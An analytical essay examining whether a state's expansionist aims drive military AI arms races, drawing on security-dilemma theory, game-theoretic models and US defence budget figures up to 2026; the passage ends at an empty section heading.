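# Whether a State's Expansionist Intentions Drive Military AI Arms Races

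## The claim, its terms and its premises

In an arms race, two or more rivals arm unusually fast in response to each other. One political explanation is that at least one state wants to take something by force, and the others arm to keep it. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* gives a short version: "Underlying political conflicts cause wars and drive arms races." Some writers now apply this explanation to military artificial intelligence (AI). If it holds there, a state has less reason to rush to develop military AI when both it and its rivals are content with the existing order.

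A government accelerates when it develops or fields a system ahead of plan, by spending more or testing less. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and tells commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment being the degree to which a system does what its makers intend). Officials must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute. The public text mentions adversaries but doesn't name any country or discuss what any adversary wants. Someone who holds the political explanation would object that nobody can weigh the two risks without knowing this, because coming second matters much more if the leader means to use its lead for conquest.

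### Terms

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2018 definition of AI, which covers any machine that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, from recognising patterns to taking action. Military AI is AI that armed forces use for weapons, targeting, intelligence, command, cyber operations or logistics. The Department of War lists seven lead projects, including Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting; Agent Network, which covers battle management from campaign planning to the strike itself; and Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Another, GenAI.mil, gives about three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. Whether these models count as military AI depends on how they are used. Sorting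 intercepted messages with one of them is a military use, while drafting a leave form with the same model is office work.

A status-quo state, or security seeker, wants to keep what it has and gains nothing from conquest as such, but it may still expand. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that states often try to control land beyond their borders to protect what lies inside them. Britain did so around India, and each buffer then seemed to need a buffer of its own. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard, and that the "gateways of India" kept getting further away from India. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, accepts that a state with no desire to expand may still start a war if it thinks its safety requires one. Fear and the desire to expand can therefore lead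 to the same invasion, but they differ in what would make the state stop. Jervis gives the example of a country that seizes foreign land to secure wartime supplies, a motive that would vanish if some authority could guarantee those supplies.

An expansionist state would carry on regardless, because it values taking territory or control from others for its own sake, beyond what its safety needs. (Glaser calls such states "greedy" and status-quo states "not-greedy", and admits that the terms are awkward.) A state that wants territory it already regards as its own is harder to classify. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, though it does not govern the island, so it would see taking Taiwan as recovering territory. For a neighbour deciding how much to arm, the merits of the claim matter less than whether the claimant would use force, and whether it would do so even if its own safety did not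 depend on the outcome. A state that meets both conditions is expansionist with respect to that territory, but it may not want anything else. Glaser treats greed as a matter of degree, which allows for states with only one fixed claim.

"Revisionist" is a broader term than "expansionist". A revisionist state wants to change the existing order, with or without force. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to build a rival institution where Beijing sets the rules. If they are right, the proposal is revisionist, but no territory would change hands, and it would give a defence ministry little evidence about whether to expect an attack. Writers on AI competition quite often switch from "revisionist" to "expansionist", but the political explanation of arms races depends on the narrower term.

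Intentions are what a government wants to do, and capabilities are what its forces would let it do. The two can conflict. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but as Jervis observes, a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Another drawback of basing policy on intentions is that leaders cannot bind their successors to them.

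### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the claim about military AI runs as follows.

1. An arms race needs at least one expansionist state.
2. Stated aims and conduct show which states are expansionist.
3. A given status-quo power faces no expansionist rival, or only a weak one.
4. Therefore that power has less reason to accelerate.

The first premise is that an arms race requires at least one expansionist state. Under this premise, such a state may still fail to set off a race, for instance because its victims are too poor or too slow to respond. One clear example of a race in which no state was expansionist would refute the premise.

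The premise about stated aims and conduct is needed to identify a state's motive, and the buffer-zone problem shows how hard that is, since states conquer territory both to expand and to protect themselves. Build-ups are ambiguous too. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, warned that Western theorists looking at Soviet forces tended to see purposeful design where they should perhaps have seen only prudence, as the Soviets understood it. That warning carries some weight because Gray, a strategist who worked largely on American policy, did more than most to popularise the political explanation.

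Whether a particular power faces an expansionist rival depends on the country and the year, and the words "or only a weak one" make the rival's capabilities matter as well as its intentions. A government could reject this step and still accept the rest of the argument.

The conclusion is modestly worded ("less reason"), but it follows only if a rival's aims are a main reason to accelerate. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, held that states race for many reasons, which differ both between and within the competing parties. One of his later examples is the MX, an American intercontinental missile. The planned number, 200, was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who did not want a force too obviously capable of a first strike against Soviet missile silos. Moscow's intentions did not settle the figure. Bargains like this one explain why a state arms, but they do not give it a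 good reason to. The four-step argument moves from explaining races to advising governments, and a peaceful world might remove the good reasons to accelerate while leaving many of the causes in place.

### Whose intentions?

"Intentions drive the race" can mean that a state races because of its own aims, its rival's aims, or its beliefs about its rival's aims. People who use the phrase seldom say which they mean. For each reading, the table shows which states would accelerate if that reading alone were true.

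| Situation | Own aims decide | Rival's aims decide | Beliefs about the rival decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both status-quo, aims known | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Both status-quo, aims unknown | Neither | Neither | Any state that suspects the other, so possibly both |
| One expansionist, aims known | The expansionist state | The status-quo state | The status-quo state |
| One expansionist, aims unknown | The expansionist state | The status-quo state | Any state that suspects the other: both, one or neither |
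| Both expansionist, aims known | Both | Both | Both |
| Both expansionist, aims unknown | Both | Both | Any state that suspects the other: both, one or neither |

If only one state is expansionist and there is no uncertainty, none of the pure readings produces a race between two states. The familiar story, in which an aggressor arms for conquest and its neighbour arms for defence, needs both the aggressor's own aims and the neighbour's response to them. Slogans about intentions tend to hide this. They also encourage people to infer "we have no reason to race" from "we want nothing that belongs to anyone else", which follows only if a state's own aims are all that counts.

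The most important case for the four-step argument is two status-quo states that cannot tell what the other intends. Neither will arm if only their actual aims matter, but both may arm if their beliefs about each other's aims matter, in which case the premise that a race needs an expansionist state is false. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* gives a formal reason to take this possibility seriously. In its model of an arms race under incomplete information, one state's build-up rationally increases the other's fears, even when neither has a psychological bias. The same uncertainty can also lead a status-quo state to arm too little because it fails to suspect an expansionist rival.

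According to Gray, Britain accepted in the early 1900s that Germany had no immediate intention of fighting, and after 1918 it accepted the same about the United States. British officials nevertheless took each country's naval building as a sign of general expansionist desires that could easily become a threat, so they were responding to an inference about its character. People who stand to benefit from such inferences can also promote them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings to press the view that China poses an existential threat to American democracy, while also asking for lighter regulation and military partnerships. The view may still be right, but a belief about China can spread in Washington for reasons unconnected with anything China has done.

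### Gray and the politics of arming

The political explanation has a long history, but its best-known modern statement is the title of Gray's article in the winter 1972–73 issue of *Foreign Policy*, "The Arms Race Is About Politics". Gray was arguing against the "action–reaction" account of the Cold War. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (Payne 2020) describes that account as holding that American deployments compelled Soviet ones, which seemed to imply that American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, expressed a related view in the same magazine when he called the superpowers two "apes on a treadmill", as the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recalls.

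Gray set out his alternative at length in 1982, arguing that the race rested "at root" on the political antagonism between the two states, part geopolitical and part ideological. He pointed out that Soviet military spending had grown by roughly 4 per cent a year under Leonid Brezhnev, whether American budgets were rising or falling. A major weapon took about ten years to develop, and Soviet planners worked in five-year cycles, so neither side could answer the other move by move, as action–reaction theorists imagined. American spending jumped after political shocks such as the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Afghanistan in 1979. Payne quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on the Soviet half of the pattern: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build".

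This is decent evidence against a tight action–reaction loop, but much weaker evidence about Soviet aims. One would expect a steady 4 per cent from a patient aggressor, but also from a large bureaucracy running on inertia, and Gray himself thought inertia played a big part in individual programmes. He also conceded that there was almost no direct evidence of the motives behind particular Soviet weapons, so he and his opponents mostly had to argue from the technology.

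Gray's thesis that arms races are about politics is also broader than the premise now drawn from it, that arms races need an expansionist state. Two states can be bitter antagonists without either wanting the other's land. Even when Gray described Soviet expansion, he described an insecure empire. In his account, Moscow could not be secure at home without Eastern Europe, and its hold on Eastern Europe was not secure without some control over Western Europe. The broader thesis is therefore easier to defend, and support for it does not automatically extend to the narrower premise.

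The debate rests on two general models of arming, which Jervis contrasted in the 1970s and Glaser later restated. In the deterrence model, the adversary is highly expansionist and not afraid. It shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender only wants to keep what it has, and treats any concession as weakness to exploit on other issues too, so the main danger is arming too little. In the spiral model, the rivals want safety, but each sees the other's precautions as aggression. They are caught in a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, and mutual fear drives the race. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives deterrence as the standard advice for facing a greedy state, and adds that an insecure state poses a harder problem because the defender then has to account for the security dilemma.

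Neither model covers a state that is both greedy and afraid, which Glaser considers their most important omission. The Soviet Union, as Gray describes it, looks a lot like such a state. Arming too little against such a state encourages it to expand, while arming in a threatening way adds to the fear that helps drive its expansion.

### One premise, two policies

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American think tank that first published Gray's 1982 paper, reprinted it in February 2026. In July it published a piece by Dodge and Hochberg, who paraphrase Gray ("tech-races are about politics"), judge China's intentions to be revisionist, and urge the United States to go as fast as it can.

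Others favour the opposite policy because they judge China differently. In *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz finds the Chinese Communist Party mostly interested in specific applications of AI, and argues that wanting to lead in a technology is not the same as wanting to dominate the world. An American crash programme might then start the race it was meant to answer. The paper is about AI powerful enough to give one country complete dominance, which is much narrower than military AI. If an American misreading can set off a race with a China that seeks no conquest, then the premise that a race needs an expansionist state is false, unless the American bid for dominance itself counts as expansion.

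In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also argue for restraint, but they rely less on what China wants than on what it could do. They think Russia's relative decline and America's nuclear deterrent keep the United States secure, and that a gap in AI matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. This is the "only a weak one" clause of the four-step argument, applied to a very well-protected defender. The reasoning would not apply to Taiwan, which has no such protection.

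One can also argue for slowing down without assuming anything about states' intentions. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in 2026, opposes an unfettered military AI race because of its cost, the bias towards escalation that researchers found in war games with AI advisers, and the loss of human control over force. These objections would still apply if one of the racing states were plainly expansionist, though its neighbours would then have more reason to race despite them.

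## Whether competition in military AI is an arms race

The premise that an arms race needs an expansionist state can explain competition in military AI only if that competition is an arms race. The Department of War calls it one. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* says the United States is replacing scattered projects with government-owned supercomputers to "win the AI arms race". James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, complains that people usually declare arms races to get more money spent, so one would expect to find such a declaration in a budget request. A fair test of whether the competition is an arms race has to ignore who calls it one.

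### Wallace's test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre uses a definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Two or more states must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

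Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet an arms race's conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policies. Lewis sees an American lead, with twice as many private-sector AI researchers as China and almost three times the private investment, but that gap hardly makes the two countries mismatched. The United States and Iran would not meet the condition of comparable strength, however fast both armed.

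Scharre concluded in 2021, on the basis of spending, that there was no AI arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total. That figure is a share, whereas Wallace's test concerns the growth of the whole military budget. Using the share is reasonable up to a point. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending, the total would have risen by less than 1 per cent, so AI couldn't have been pushing American spending up at an arms-race pace. But AI spending itself could still have been growing very fast.

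Wallace's threshold also conflicts with an undisputed case of an arms race. Wallace would call Gray's figure of 4 per cent a year for the Soviet Union normal, yet Scharre lists the American–Soviet nuclear competition among the classic arms races. Scharre notes that other scholars set the threshold elsewhere or use none, so falling below Wallace's threshold is evidence that a competition is not an arms race, but it is not conclusive.

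### The figures up to 2026

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. Six months later the Department of War asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI in fiscal year 2027, about 4 per cent of a $1.45 trillion request. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a larger figure, $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", or about 7 per cent of the request. Both figures appear to include the same government-owned data centres, so adding them would count the data centres twice.

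*Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group at the Belfer Center, estimates that world spending on military AI was $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and expects it to reach $38.8 billion by 2028. That would mean growth of about a third every year after 2023, far above Wallace's threshold if it were applied to AI alone. But the 2028 estimate is little more than 1 per cent of total world military spending in 2025, which was $2.88 trillion according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

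| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (US, fiscal 2020) | AI research and development | Purchases of finished systems; private investment |
| $9.2 billion (world, 2023) | An estimate of all military spending on AI | Any breakdown by country |
| $58.5 billion (US request, fiscal 2027) | Data centres, data, commercial models, command software and other AI applications | Much of the drone programme |
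| $102.5 billion (US request, fiscal 2027) | $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for data centres, $2.9 billion for other AI projects | AI money in the ordinary budget; $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems |

The drone money has attracted the most attention. Most of it would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). This increase is a misleading measure of AI spending. The department describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, and only $4.5 billion of it is for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. Another $14.4 billion is for defending sites against drones, and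 $13.5 billion is for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers.

Even so, the request would change the result of Wallace's test. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the whole request 44 per cent above the amount enacted for 2026. The $102.5 billion alone equals about a tenth of the 2026 budget, so AI and drones could now raise total spending at something like an arms-race rate, which they couldn't in 2020.

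Congress has not yet approved this money, however. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass separately through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The ordinary budget contains $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group. In mid-November, Rainey (2026) called the full request a long shot in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, and Defense Daily called the package's prospects tenuous, with Republicans about to lose their majority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If the ordinary budget of $1.1 trillion passes and the package doesn't, American military spending will rise by about 9 per cent before inflation, which is fast but below Wallace's threshold.

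The failure of the reconciliation package need not slow military AI very much. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department would then consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. The department could then arm itself with AI much faster while its total budget followed a normal path, and a test based on total budgets would not detect the faster buildup.

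These figures cover only the United States, whereas Wallace requires abnormal growth on both sides at once. Some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States, according to an April 2026 New York Times report that The Indian Express republished as *Mutually automated destruction*. But many of the relevant budgets are classified, and even if the two countries spend similar amounts, that wouldn't show how fast China's spending is growing.

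### Why AI is hard to count

Bloomberg Government's estimate of $5 billion in United States spending in 2020 is higher than the Belfer Center's estimate for the entire world in 2022. It's far more likely that the two estimates used different definitions of AI than that world spending fell in between.

Any definition will be somewhat arbitrary because AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which armies use so widely that no ministry could sensibly record its spending on them as a single item. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, made the same comparison to the Times and pointed out that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. Lewis goes further and says AI is not an arm at all. That seems right about a language model but wrong about a drone that picks its own targets, which is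 a weapon that analysts can count much as earlier analysts counted battleships.

Private companies also pay for most AI development. Scharre argued that including their spending would raise the total but weaken the case for calling the competition an arms race, because most of the money doesn't go into weapons. However, when the Pentagon gives its staff access to commercial models, its budget greatly understates the capability it gains, because the companies paid most of the cost of developing those models. The Belfer Center notes that smaller states can also license models without paying to build their own.

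Rivals can't see some of the progress even when they look hard for it. Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can compare numbers of aircraft and tanks, but may have no way of knowing whether its swarming algorithm is better than the enemy's without fighting. States therefore have to judge each other by what they can observe. Intelligence officials told the Times that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, weapons deals and military displays. One of those displays led to the best-documented case of action and reaction in military AI.

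### The parade and the factory

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces showed several models of drone that could fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American combat drone programme was behind China's, three US defence and intelligence officials told the Times. The Pentagon pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 the defence firm Anduril began making self-flying drones that look similar to the Chinese ones at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio. Production started three months ahead of schedule, which one defence official called part of an effort to close the gap with China.

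This is a very clear example of acceleration, in which a rival displayed a weapon, officials felt behind, and a production date moved forward. But the parade explains little beyond the three months. The new factory opened half a year after the parade and ahead of an existing schedule, so it was almost certainly planned before the parade. The Pentagon had also announced its Replicator programme in 2023, to field large numbers of cheap drones as a counter to China. By 2025 Replicator was "limping along" (Defense One, 2026), and later that year the Pentagon folded it into the autonomous warfare group. American officials were therefore already responding to China, though rather slowly, and the parade seems to have sped them up.

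Other parts of military AI look more like ordinary modernisation. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage and other intelligence automatically, recalled that the US military was collecting more data than anyone could make sense of. It would have had that problem even without a rival in AI. China published its national AI plan three months after Maven began, so the two states seem to have been adopting the same technology more than reacting to each other. The American military had used AI to plan transport and supplies in the 1990s, long before either government made the technology a strategic priority.

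Other countries' wars are another cause. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars probably speed up military AI competition by demonstrating and spreading new capabilities. The Department of War justifies its mass purchase of small drones by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts", which would be a reason to buy them regardless of what China was doing.

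Wallace excludes growth that comes from domestic forces, and the 2027 request reflects many of them. The department's budget slides list "More Jobs" among the benefits. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts foreign threats first, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also cites changes in technology and the low munitions stocks that the year's operations exposed. No one can say how much of the total each reason accounts for.

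The parade story also shows only Americans reacting to China. To call this a race, we would need evidence that Beijing then sped up in response to Ohio or a similar American move. That evidence may exist in classified files. Until more of it is public, "arms race" is a plausible description of the competition in autonomous combat drones, where there are weapons to count and at least one side is visibly hurrying, but a poor description of military AI as a whole.

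### Building and adopting

Scharre prefers to call the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which both sides have access to the technology and each tries to work out how to use it first. In a race to build, states try to have better or more numerous systems than their rivals, and money and factory output are fair measures of who is ahead. Scharre thinks adoption has mattered more in most tactical revolutions, where armies gained more from finding the best way to use the tank or the aeroplane than from getting it first.

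Measures to speed up military AI can require very different amounts of money. The 2027 request includes $46 billion for data centres and an additional $500 million for the "pace-setting projects" meant to speed AI adoption across the department. The January memorandum's 30-day deadline and its board for waiving rules cost almost nothing by comparison. Either could do more to accelerate military AI than a large purchase, and neither would show up in Wallace's test.

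A state has reasons to adopt a useful technology even when it fears nobody, which is a problem for the argument from expansionist aims. Scharre notes that income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which was slow to industrialise, it rose by 7 per cent. He expects the larger long-term advantages of AI to come from civilian uses too. A contented state with contented neighbours would still want those gains, and it would probably also want them in its army's supply system.

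Rivalry can still drive militaries to adopt AI, and Scharre is willing to call this a "race" in the biologist's sense. Predators and prey evolve to be faster in response to each other, and neither ends up better off. Armed forces might likewise hand more decisions to machines to keep up with an enemy who has already done so, until humans have less control over the fighting and neither side has gained an advantage. This could happen without abnormal spending by either side.

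Militaries in a hurry to adopt a technology may also cut back on testing, a form of acceleration that doesn't show up in budgets. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, and no rival was about to field a similar aircraft.

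## How states that want only security can end up racing

Two states can arm against each other even though both are content with what they have. This problem, called the security dilemma, is the main objection to the premise that an arms race needs an expansionist state. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) credits John Herz with identifying it in 1950 and Jervis with working out when it is severe or mild.

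The dilemma arises because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. A state that fears attack buys weapons, and most weapons that protect its territory would also help it take someone else's. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so the neighbour arms as well, and the first state then faces a stronger rival.

Jervis compares this to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Similarly, each state would most like neither side to arm. Its second choice is to be armed alone, its third is for both to be armed, and the worst outcome is to be the only one unarmed. A state that doubts its rival's restraint will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither did. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by arming whatever the other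 does, so even complete confidence in its rival's restraint would not stop a state from arming.

A British army memorandum from 1903, quoted by Jervis, shows how officials' reasoning can create this problem. The officials compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both built one, Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. The officials concluded that Britain should build, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would.

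*The Security Dilemma Revisited* points out a gap in the usual account. A rival's response explains why a state ends up less safe than it was just after its own build-up, but not why it ends up less safe than it was beforehand. One possible reason is that the new weapons favour the attacker, so equal additions make each side better able to overrun the other. Another is that the build-up changes the rival's opinion of the state, making the rival more hostile as well as better armed.

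### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two questions. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This includes both how much a state must spend to offset a rival's spending and whether it is better off striking first with the forces it already has.

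Arms races depend most on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on new forces. Suppose it takes 50 cents. If one state adds $100 million, the other can restore its safety with $50 million. The first then needs only $25 million, and the increases soon become negligible. If it takes two dollars, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million and so on until one state runs out of money.

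The second question is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a status-quo state can protect itself without alarming others, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions. The possible answers to the two questions combine to give four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Status-quo states behave like aggressors, and races are likely. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Status-quo states can often find policies that suit them all. |
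| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Purchases of offensive weapons give warning. | Doubly stable. Status-quo states have little reason to buy offensive weapons. |

Jervis thinks that most periods of history fit the top right-hand case, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. But he argues that the European powers would have been in the safest case, at the bottom right, if they had understood the weapons they already had. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but governments planned to win quickly by attacking. Officials' mistaken beliefs about a technology can therefore leave their states less safe than the technology itself would.

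Nuclear weapons complicate the table. Nobody can defend a country against a large nuclear attack, but an attacker that cannot escape retaliation gains nothing by attacking. Jervis treats this deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence. Each side can keep enough weapons to retaliate without matching everything the other builds, although they may still compete over allies and territory outside their homelands.

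### Where military AI falls

On the second question, military AI falls mostly in the top row. Software that recognises a tank works equally well for an invading army and a defending one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) noted that some tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines could already detect targets and manoeuvre on their own, and that militaries were also putting AI into command centres and logistics.

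Jervis gives some rough signs that a weapon is defensive, and few uses of AI show them. The clearest sign is immobility, since a fort cannot occupy anyone's land. AI systems that protect fixed sites from drones probably come closest. But even air defences can support an attack if they move with the troops or cover the battlefield, as Egypt's did in its 1973 attack on Israel.

Observers may be able to photograph a drone, but they can't see which targets its software will accept or how many other drones it can coordinate with, a problem that did not arise with forts. Jervis expected status-quo states to get warning of an attack because offensive weapons usually take time to buy and are hard to hide, but a software update may be both quick and invisible. If officials meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new commercial AI models, rivals will have much less time to notice a change than they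 would with a shipbuilding programme.

Whether AI favours offence or defence is unsettled. Cheap drones that destroy expensive vehicles seem to help the defender, but analysts drew a similar conclusion too early after the 1973 war, when they thought $20,000 missiles had given defenders back the advantage over half-million-dollar tanks. Later studies cast doubt on this, and in 1978 Jervis declined to give a firm judgment.

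The argument that AI favours offence rests largely on speed and surprise, which Jervis associates with attack. The most worrying possibility is that AI could make missile submarines easy to find. Nuclear powers would then lose much of the protection that now lets them ignore each other's smaller build-ups. Jervis counts anti-submarine weapons as offensive in a nuclear contest because they threaten the missiles that make retaliation certain. Meserole asks how swarms of unmanned submarines would change naval warfare but does not answer the question.

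Whether AI favours attackers or defenders probably also depends on where the fighting happens. Attackers who cross water arrive a few at a time and are vulnerable on the way, so drone swarms could help the defender in the Taiwan Strait even if they help the attacker on an open plain. AI may have no single offence–defence balance, just as the engine had none.

Meserole argues that new military technology worsens the security dilemma because nobody knows how rivals will use it or how powerful it will become, and that AI creates both kinds of doubt. In the 1930s the major powers understood in general what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but not how Germany would combine them. He suggests public demonstrations as a partial remedy and gives the example of a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones. But the Beijing parade made the Pentagon hurry, which is a reason to doubt this advice,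 since seeing what a state can do may be what frightens its rival.

### Why a build-up raises suspicion

Some theorists, including Jervis, partly blamed arms races on psychological bias. A government knows that its own weapons are defensive, assumes that its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's response as a sign of aggression. If bias were the only cause, clear-headed officials could avoid such races.

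*The Security Dilemma Revisited* points out that if a greedy state and a security seeker would buy the same weapons, the purchase gives no information about which one is buying. A state that cannot read a rival's motives should therefore not change its opinion of them after such a purchase, rather than assume the worst.

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows how states can learn about a rival from its arms build-up. In Kydd's model, each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and neither knows which the other is or how much the other fears it. Each gathers its own intelligence, which leaves some security seekers trusting and others fearful. The states then decide whether to build up their arms, and they learn from each other's decisions.

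This example uses illustrative numbers that are not Kydd's. Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of being greedy. Greedy rivals always build, while security seekers build only if they are fearful, and half of them are. Out of 100 possible rivals, 20 greedy ones and 40 fearful security seekers will build. If the rival builds, the chance that it is greedy therefore rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If it doesn't build, the chance falls to zero.

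A build-up makes a state look more dangerous only because some security-seeking states would have felt safe enough not to build. If all of them built, an observer could learn nothing about a state's intentions from a build-up. A state that arms out of fear therefore seems more threatening because its rival cannot be sure that it is afraid. Even an unbiased rival would draw this conclusion if it thought the state might already feel secure.

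Conversely, a trusting state that refrains from building weapons can identify itself as a security seeker. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that racing and war would badly hurt, are especially likely to refrain in order to show that they mean no harm. A weak state's restraint is plausibly more convincing because it would need the extra weapons for a conquest, while a strong state could skip a round of building and attack anyway.

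The United States and China are both strong, and a war between them would be ruinous. This gives both a reason for restraint, but a government saves very little by forgoing the cheaper ways of speeding up military AI.

### How a small doubt spreads

In Kydd's model, states come in a few distinct types, and security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reach a bleaker result by letting states differ by degrees. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, *c*, but not the other's. A state loses *d* if only the other builds, and gains *μ*, before subtracting its cost, if only it builds.

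| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **State does not build** | −*d* | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds. On average, building is worth (1 − *p*)·*μ* − *c*, and not building is worth −*p*·*d*. A state therefore builds if

*c* ≤ *p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*μ*.

A state whose cost is below *μ* will build even if it is certain that its rival won't. Every other state would hold back if it were certain that its rival would too. All states, including those that always build, would rather that nobody built than that everybody did.

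Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.5, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 9. Only the 5.6 per cent of states with costs below 0.5 build regardless of what their rivals do. But every state knows that its rival may be one of these, so states with slightly higher costs build as a precaution. Their rivals have to allow for that too, so states with still higher costs build, and so on.

| Step of reasoning | Chance that the rival builds | Highest cost at which a state builds | Share of states that build |
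|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 1.03 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 1.58 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 17.6% | 2.17 | 24.1% |
| 7 | 38.3% | 4.14 | 46.0% |
| 12 | 81.3% | 8.22 | 91.3% |
| 13 | 91.3% | above 9 | 100% |

At the thirteenth step every state builds. This is the model's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which neither state would want to change its own choice. In 89 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, neither state is the kind that always builds, but they race anyway.

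The result depends on how the costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the doubt spreads to every state if, for every cost *c*, the share of states with costs no higher than *c* is at least *c*/*d*. When costs are evenly distributed from 0 to 9, that share is *c*/9, which is always large enough. When they run from 0 to 20, it is only *c*/20, and the doubt stops spreading early. At first 2.5 per cent of states build, and the share that build settles at about 4.8 per cent.

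In the 0-to-20 case, the share of states that build would fall back to 4.8 per cent even if every state began by expecting its rival to build. Half would still refuse, because their costs exceed 10, the most they could lose. Once states knew this, only about 26 per cent would build, then 15 per cent, and eventually 4.8 per cent. This example goes beyond the published model, which assumes that every cost is below *d*. Under that assumption, a race is still avoidable if states with low costs are rare enough, but it remains possible because all states will build if they all expect a race.

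### What the numbers stand for

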